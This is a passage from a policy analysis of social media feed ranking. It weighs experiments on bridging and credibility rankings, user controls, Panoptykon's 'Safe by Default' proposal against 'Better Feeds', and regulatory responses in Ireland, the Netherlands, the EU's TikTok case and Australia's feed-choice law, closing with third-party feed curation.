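This was a simulation on a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. It also had an answer for every tweet. On a real platform most people never press a feedback button, so a feed that depends on those buttons would have far less data.

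### Ranking for bridging and credibility

The second change has had a larger test, in live feeds. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. Before users saw the top 30–50 posts that each platform had selected, a browser extension reordered them, removed some or added others. The team randomly assigned people to one of five alternative rankings or to the platforms' own in an experiment that ran for six months.

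Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. That is a small change, but the gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

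Only two rankings individually had a statistically significant effect on polarisation. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. The other added news from 95 credible and ideologically varied outlets, up to 15% of the feed. Promoting the constructive posts without demoting the toxic ones had no significant effect. Neither did the version closest to the table's bridging score, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, so the experiment cannot establish which method is best.

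Other experiments suggest that feeds can improve without driving people away. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the position of hostile partisan posts in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Stray and colleagues put the resulting reduction in affective polarization at 2.1 points on the same scale. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, in which more diverse feeds cut exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform about as much. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and individuals' behavior changed only modestly.

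These results support the second change better than the first, but they don't show how the second would work with profiling off. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the platforms chose the initial posts as usual, and the new rankings worked on that selection. None of these experiments removed behavioural data, and doing so would change the selection.

### Do controls and friction work?

People will use controls only if they can see a result. In 2022 Mozilla studied YouTube's feedback buttons with more than 22,000 volunteers. The most effective, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11%. This supports Panoptykon's complaint about misleading buttons. Explicit feedback could still be useful, because YouTube decides how much its system responds to a click.

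Simpler controls can help. In an experiment on smartphone settings, the UK government's *Active choices* project found that people chose more accurately, understood the consequences better and felt more in control when a slider bundled several settings together. But participants were choosing on behalf of an assigned persona, and the test put the settings in front of them. It therefore didn't show whether people would open such a menu unprompted, and the reason for having safe defaults is that they might not.

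The evidence for friction is mixed. Allcott's work on self-imposed limits suggests that people use social media less when they get help to stop. Limits on resharing look less promising as a way to reduce polarisation. In an experiment during the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds, and Stray and colleagues note that this had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Limiting resharing might still slow the spread of false stories.

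### The rival proposal: long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* argues that today's default and a chronological or non-personalised feed are not the only options. It says platforms should optimise for long-term user value, meaning what people would want on reflection. Szymielewicz quotes its analogy of a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest eats them all, although the guest had meant to eat more healthily.

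The institute's core guidance makes long-term value the default only for minors. If a platform knows too little about what serves a minor, it should provide a non-personalised feed. A second list of recommendations extends the default to everyone. Platforms would also have to offer a choice of recommender systems and honour users' preferences about what to show or block. To check the results, they would exclude some users from design changes for at least a year, publish a comparison with other users and have it independently audited.

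The main difference from *Safe by Default* is that a platform could still observe behaviour and use some engagement data. Szymielewicz recommends both frameworks and doesn't dwell on this difference, but it matters for the problem of scarce feedback. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies already predict how users would answer a survey about a post, and that using such surveys in ranking can improve retention. These predictions normally require behavioural data. Panoptykon's default would forbid using that data, and so give up one of the more practical ways to act on what people say they want.

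*Better Feeds* has its own weakness because it would let the platform choose how to measure long-term value. Jonathan Stray told Tech Policy Press that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention, and that people who return for months or years are probably getting something out of it. A company could use the same reasoning to claim that its current feed already provides long-term value, and keep it. The duty to publish the measure would expose this but not prevent it.

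### Dull feeds, credible sources and who runs the tests

Stray's point is also the best argument that Panoptykon's feed would be dull. Szymielewicz replies that today's alternatives are bad because they are chronological or trending, and that users could shape a better one. Her reply is plausible for people who declare their interests, but a new user who skips the prompt gives the system almost no information, so the platform would have to fall back on the recent or popular posts she criticises.

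People may also switch back to a profiled feed, or leave for another app, as some did in the 2020 experiment. A rule that covered every large platform would make leaving less attractive, but people could still turn profiling back on. If many did so with a good alternative as the default, that would be much stronger evidence of what users want than the current low use of Article 38 feeds.

Somebody has to choose the criteria for credibility, although *Safe by Default* describes it as objective. Szymielewicz suggests signals such as transparent ownership and editorial standards, and concedes that criteria people can inspect and contest are "easier said than done". Such signals could favor an inaccurate but well-documented state broadcaster over an accurate small outlet that doesn't publish its ownership structure. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, even adding news from an expert-vetted list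 did not improve people's knowledge of current events, and users who received the news reported worse experiences.

Panoptykon responds to much of this by arguing that nobody will know what works until somebody tries. People vs Big Tech would have the platforms do the testing, guided by the Commission and its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. That guidance would need to be firm, because a company can run a good test and still ignore the result. For example, Meta tested hiding like counts on Instagram in Project Daisy. The change had positive effects for teenagers but reduced revenue and engagement, Tech Policy Press reports, and Meta launched it switched off by default.

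## How have regulators and lawmakers responded, and what does Panoptykon now ask for?

In the EU, no regulator has yet made a large platform turn profiling off by default. Ireland came closest in December 2023, three months before *Safe by Default*, when its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, published a draft Online Safety Code for video-sharing platforms. Its measures included turning off, by default, profiling-based recommender algorithms and any use of sensitive data such as political views, religion or health. Many large platforms have their EU headquarters in Dublin, so the measure would have affected users across Europe, as RTÉ's *Not enough or too much* points out.

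### Ireland's draft code

The draft would have required a platform to write a safety plan for its recommender system, consider the listed measures, and explain "whether and how" it had adopted them. Adopting them was optional, so a company could have kept profiling turned on if it gave its reasons.

More than sixty organisations, including the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), asked the regulator to delete that wording and make the measures strict requirements. Their *Joint submission on the draft Online Safety Code*, sent on 31 January 2024, argued that the change would cost platforms almost nothing. Article 38 of the DSA already obliges the largest ones to build a feed without profiling, so only the default would differ. The organisations also wanted notifications off by default, no infinite scroll or autoplay, and ranking by signs of quality instead of engagement. These demands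 closely resemble those in *Safe by Default*, which came out five weeks later. People vs Big Tech signed the submission, but Panoptykon did not.

The signatories cited a poll in which 82% of people in Ireland supported the measures, but the question was whether companies should have to stop collecting data on things like people's sexual desires, health and political views and using it to pick videos. The result is good evidence that people dislike feeds built on sensitive data, but it doesn't show what they think of a feed that learns which football clips they watch.

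On 27 May 2024 the regulator submitted the code to the European Commission without the measures. It told RTÉ that a default-off rule was "not intended to be in the first Code" and that it could deal with recommender systems better through the DSA. The first explanation fits the draft, which described the safety plan as a supplementary measure. ICCL (2024) called the removal a "dangerous U-turn", and its senior fellow Johnny Ryan said nobody knew the reason for it. TikTok had objected that the regulator's approach went further than the DSA and conflicted with it, but this does not prove that lobbying caused the regulator to remove the measures.

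Simon McGarr, a solicitor who criticised much of the code, thought such a decision should probably be made at EU level. Campaigners feared that the DSA route would be slow, and the Commission did not directly challenge a platform's engagement-based ranking until November 2026.

### The 2024 elections and a Dutch court

A cross-party group of MEPs had already urged the Commission to apply the Irish draft's measures across the EU under Article 35. The March 2024 letter to the Commission, sent before the European elections, contained a similar demand. People vs Big Tech released the letter and named Global Witness, Digital Action, Ekō and the Real Facebook Oversight Board among its signatories. The press release does not name Panoptykon as a signatory, but Panoptykon co-published the accompanying briefing, and Szymielewicz used the release to call on the Commission to "define safe defaults".

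The Commission published its election guidelines on 26 March 2024. They advise very large platforms to give users meaningful choices and controls over their feeds, explain how their recommender systems work, and make election disinformation less prominent. The guidelines are not binding and do not recommend turning profiling off by default. The Commission had been consulting on a draft since February, so the timing alone doesn't show that the letter changed anything.

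In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court went further than the guidelines, though on a narrower point. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the feed without profiling hard to find and did not remember that a user had chosen it. The court ordered Meta to make the option directly accessible to users in the Netherlands and to keep it on once they had selected it. Meta had two weeks to comply or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. It said it would appeal.

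The court treated a choice that keeps disappearing as a manipulative design under Article 25, which is how Gahntz and Pershan had hoped regulators would use it. But the order protects only people who have chosen the non-profiled feed, so Meta could still start everyone on the profiled one.

### The Commission's findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The first, on 6 February, concerned addictive design, specifically infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission considered that TikTok would have to change its basic design, perhaps by limiting these features over time, enforcing real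 screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026). A second set, in July, dealt with the protection of minors.

The third set, on 6 November, concerns the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. This effect is very close to the fourth hypothesis in *Fixing Recommender Systems*. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based system.

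The investigators chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, since the alleged harm comes from repetition. They analysed about 20,000 with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This suggests that a regulator can build a case without all the technical disclosures Panoptykon asked for in its first briefing. But the Commission had TikTok's internal documents and data, which outside researchers lack.

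The Commission also concluded that TikTok's own remedies do not work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, "not interested" stops having an effect after a while, and the models meant to vary the feed are ineffective. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds a related weakness in TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok supported its rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos it had removed. Its models for varying the feed deal with videos it leaves up, so the removal figures don't measure whether someone is still getting one diet video after another.

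TikTok may have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which revealed that when TikTok introduced changes meant to prevent repeated exposure, it withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. Comparing the whole control group with other users might show what effect the changes had, which one death cannot.

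The remedies overlap with the briefings' demands, but they are narrower:

| | What the Commission wants or has suggested | What the briefings ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit preferences | More weight in the For You feed | The only personal signals in the default feed |
| Viewing time | No longer a basis for recommendations | No behavioural profiling of any kind by default |
| User controls | Easier to reach and effective | The same, with sliders, a hard stop and a reset |
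| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Disable or limit over time (February) | Remove |
| Default feed | A changed For You feed | A feed with profiling off |

How close the two are depends on what replaces viewing time. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that TikTok should give explicit preferences more weight, which would leave room for other signals. In Martin's stricter account, recommendations would be based on what users explicitly say they want instead of implicit signals. Even then, someone would have to decide whether a like is explicit. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen named likes among the things that lead users down rabbit holes, while the first briefing's glossary listed them as both explicit and implicit signals.

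Dropping viewing time would also make it harder for users to avoid unwanted videos. Skipping them worked quickly in Jamie and colleagues' audit, but this depends on TikTok measuring how long people watch. Without that measurement, users would have to press a button instead, and the Commission has found that the button's effect wears off. TikTok would need to fix its explicit controls before it stopped using viewing time.

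TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control". It can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. None of this shows that Panoptykon influenced the case, and officials credit their own two-and-a-half-year investigation.

They do say that the investigation inspired part of the KIDS Act, a law on children's online safety that the Commission proposed in September 2026. The act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could be a large loophole, because a platform using a weighted formula like the one at the start could add a survey score with a tiny weight and leave the order of posts almost unchanged.

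### Australia's choice of feed

Australia plans to let users choose their default feed. Its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The act gives the government power to carry out a plan called "My Feed, My Way", which would require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice between a default feed with personalised recommendations and one with posts from the accounts they follow. The communications minister said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* that the choice is for people over 16.

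So the law requires a prompt that asks people to choose, which is more than an opt-out but less than an opt-in. Secomb reports in *Anika Wells’ social media algorithm laws questioned* that the government calls this a "neutral choice". Safety advocates and the Greens had wanted a non-algorithmic feed for everyone who did not turn recommendations on, and Rintoul notes in *Social media laws* that the September draft fell short of this. The prompt is still stronger than Article 38, because people don't have to look for it. Its effect depends largely on which feed people get if they close it without choosing.

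The broader duty takes effect in late 2027, after a twelve-month transition. Before the feed choice takes effect, the minister must make rules on which services have to offer it and how the controls work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The opposition says it will repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election.

The September draft was much stricter for younger users. The law firm Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* explains that the draft would have barred social media services from providing features such as recommender engines and endless feeds to children under 16, whether or not they had an account.

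A platform may keep collecting data even on adults who choose the second feed. An expert in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* objects that "You cannot opt out of being profiled". The second feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, and users can't ask for more local news or fewer diet videos. Szymielewicz blames this kind of feed for the low use of Article 38 options.

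### Letting outsiders rank the feed

Platforms have little commercial reason to build an alternative that competes with their main feed. Third-party curation would let an independent provider rank posts while the platform continues to host them, a separation often called unbundling.

By calling for unbundling, Panoptykon is returning to the demand behind its failed 2021 amendment to the DSA. ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, has argued for unbundling in a paper with People vs Big Tech. Szymielewicz returned to the idea in her February 2026 essays.

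Take the user from the earlier example, who is interested in housing and has posts A and B waiting in her feed. Under one version of unbundling:

1. She opens the platform's settings and picks a ranking service, perhaps one run by a public broadcaster.
2. The platform gathers candidate posts and takes out those that break the law or its rules.
3. It sends the rest to the service, with whatever information about her she has agreed to share.
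4. The service scores the posts. If it uses the bridging rule, the explanation of the rent law comes before the attack on the party that opposed it.
5. The platform shows her the posts in that order, along with its usual advertisements.

A user who dislikes the result can change services and keep her contacts and old posts. Interoperability between networks would go further by letting her still reach people on the platform she left.

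Bluesky already works roughly like this. Independent feed services send it lists of posts, and its app displays them. Stray and colleagues also re-ranked feeds on much larger platforms with their browser extension, so the idea is technically sound. But a provider that wanted a better pool of posts than the platform's own selection would need access to far more posts, and therefore to more people's data.

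### Three legal routes

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a 2022 EU law on the market power of the largest technology companies. Its Article 7 requires the companies it covers to make their messaging services interoperable with those of rivals, but does not apply to social networks. The Commission was required to consider adding social networks in a review due by May 2026. Adding them would take an amendment approved by both Parliament and the Council. For now, the DMA does not oblige any platform to admit an outside ranking service. It does give users, and services they authorise, continuous access to the users' data. A ranking service could use that data to learn what someone likes, but not to reorder posts inside the Facebook app.

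The second route is the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. It contains nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Neither Parliament nor the Council has yet taken a position on it. The Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU proposals to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, as Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026).

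Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would let people turn off addictive features. This again helps only those who do so. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the new bans on manipulative design but argues that the Commission still leaves too much of the work to users. She advises European Digital Rights, a network to which Panoptykon belongs. Letting users turn off autoplay does not let another company rank their feed, so unbundling would need a separate duty. Parliament and the Council could add one during the negotiations.

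Of the three, only the DSA could support such a measure without new legislation. The Commission could recommend outside curation in guidelines under Article 35, or a platform could offer it to settle a case. But a platform can also propose a milder remedy, and the changes the Commission has sought from TikTok all concern TikTok's own feed.

### Privacy, security, money and habit

A feed is made of other people's posts. A user can agree to share her own data with a ranking service, but she can't consent for a cousin whose holiday photos are visible only to friends. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began this way, when an app that about 270,000 people installed collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Bluesky largely avoids the problem because its posts are public.

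One solution is to send providers only public posts, but then they can't rank the posts from friends that many people most want to see. Another is to run the provider's algorithm on the user's phone or the platform's servers, which protects the user's contacts better because the posts never reach the provider. If the algorithm runs on the platform's servers, though, the provider has to trust a competitor to run it properly.

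A fraudulent feed provider could steal data, and a government could run a popular feed that secretly favours its own side. Licensing and audits would reduce these risks, but a platform that issues the licences can shut out rivals. A public regulator would be safer, although it would influence who may rank the news.

It is also unclear who would pay for ranking by outside providers. Platforms fund ranking from advertising, but an outside provider would have to process a constant stream of posts without that income. A share of the advertising revenue would solve this but would also reward the provider for keeping people scrolling. Subscriptions would avoid that incentive but exclude people who can't or won't pay. Public broadcasters, charities or public grants could support some services, but probably not enough to serve everybody.

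People might not switch in any case, since few change to an Article 38 feed and choosing a provider takes more effort. Supporters can reply that outside providers might offer better feeds, and that a prompt like Australia's would make them easier to find. But outside curation would not help people who never choose a provider, so it cannot replace safe defaults.
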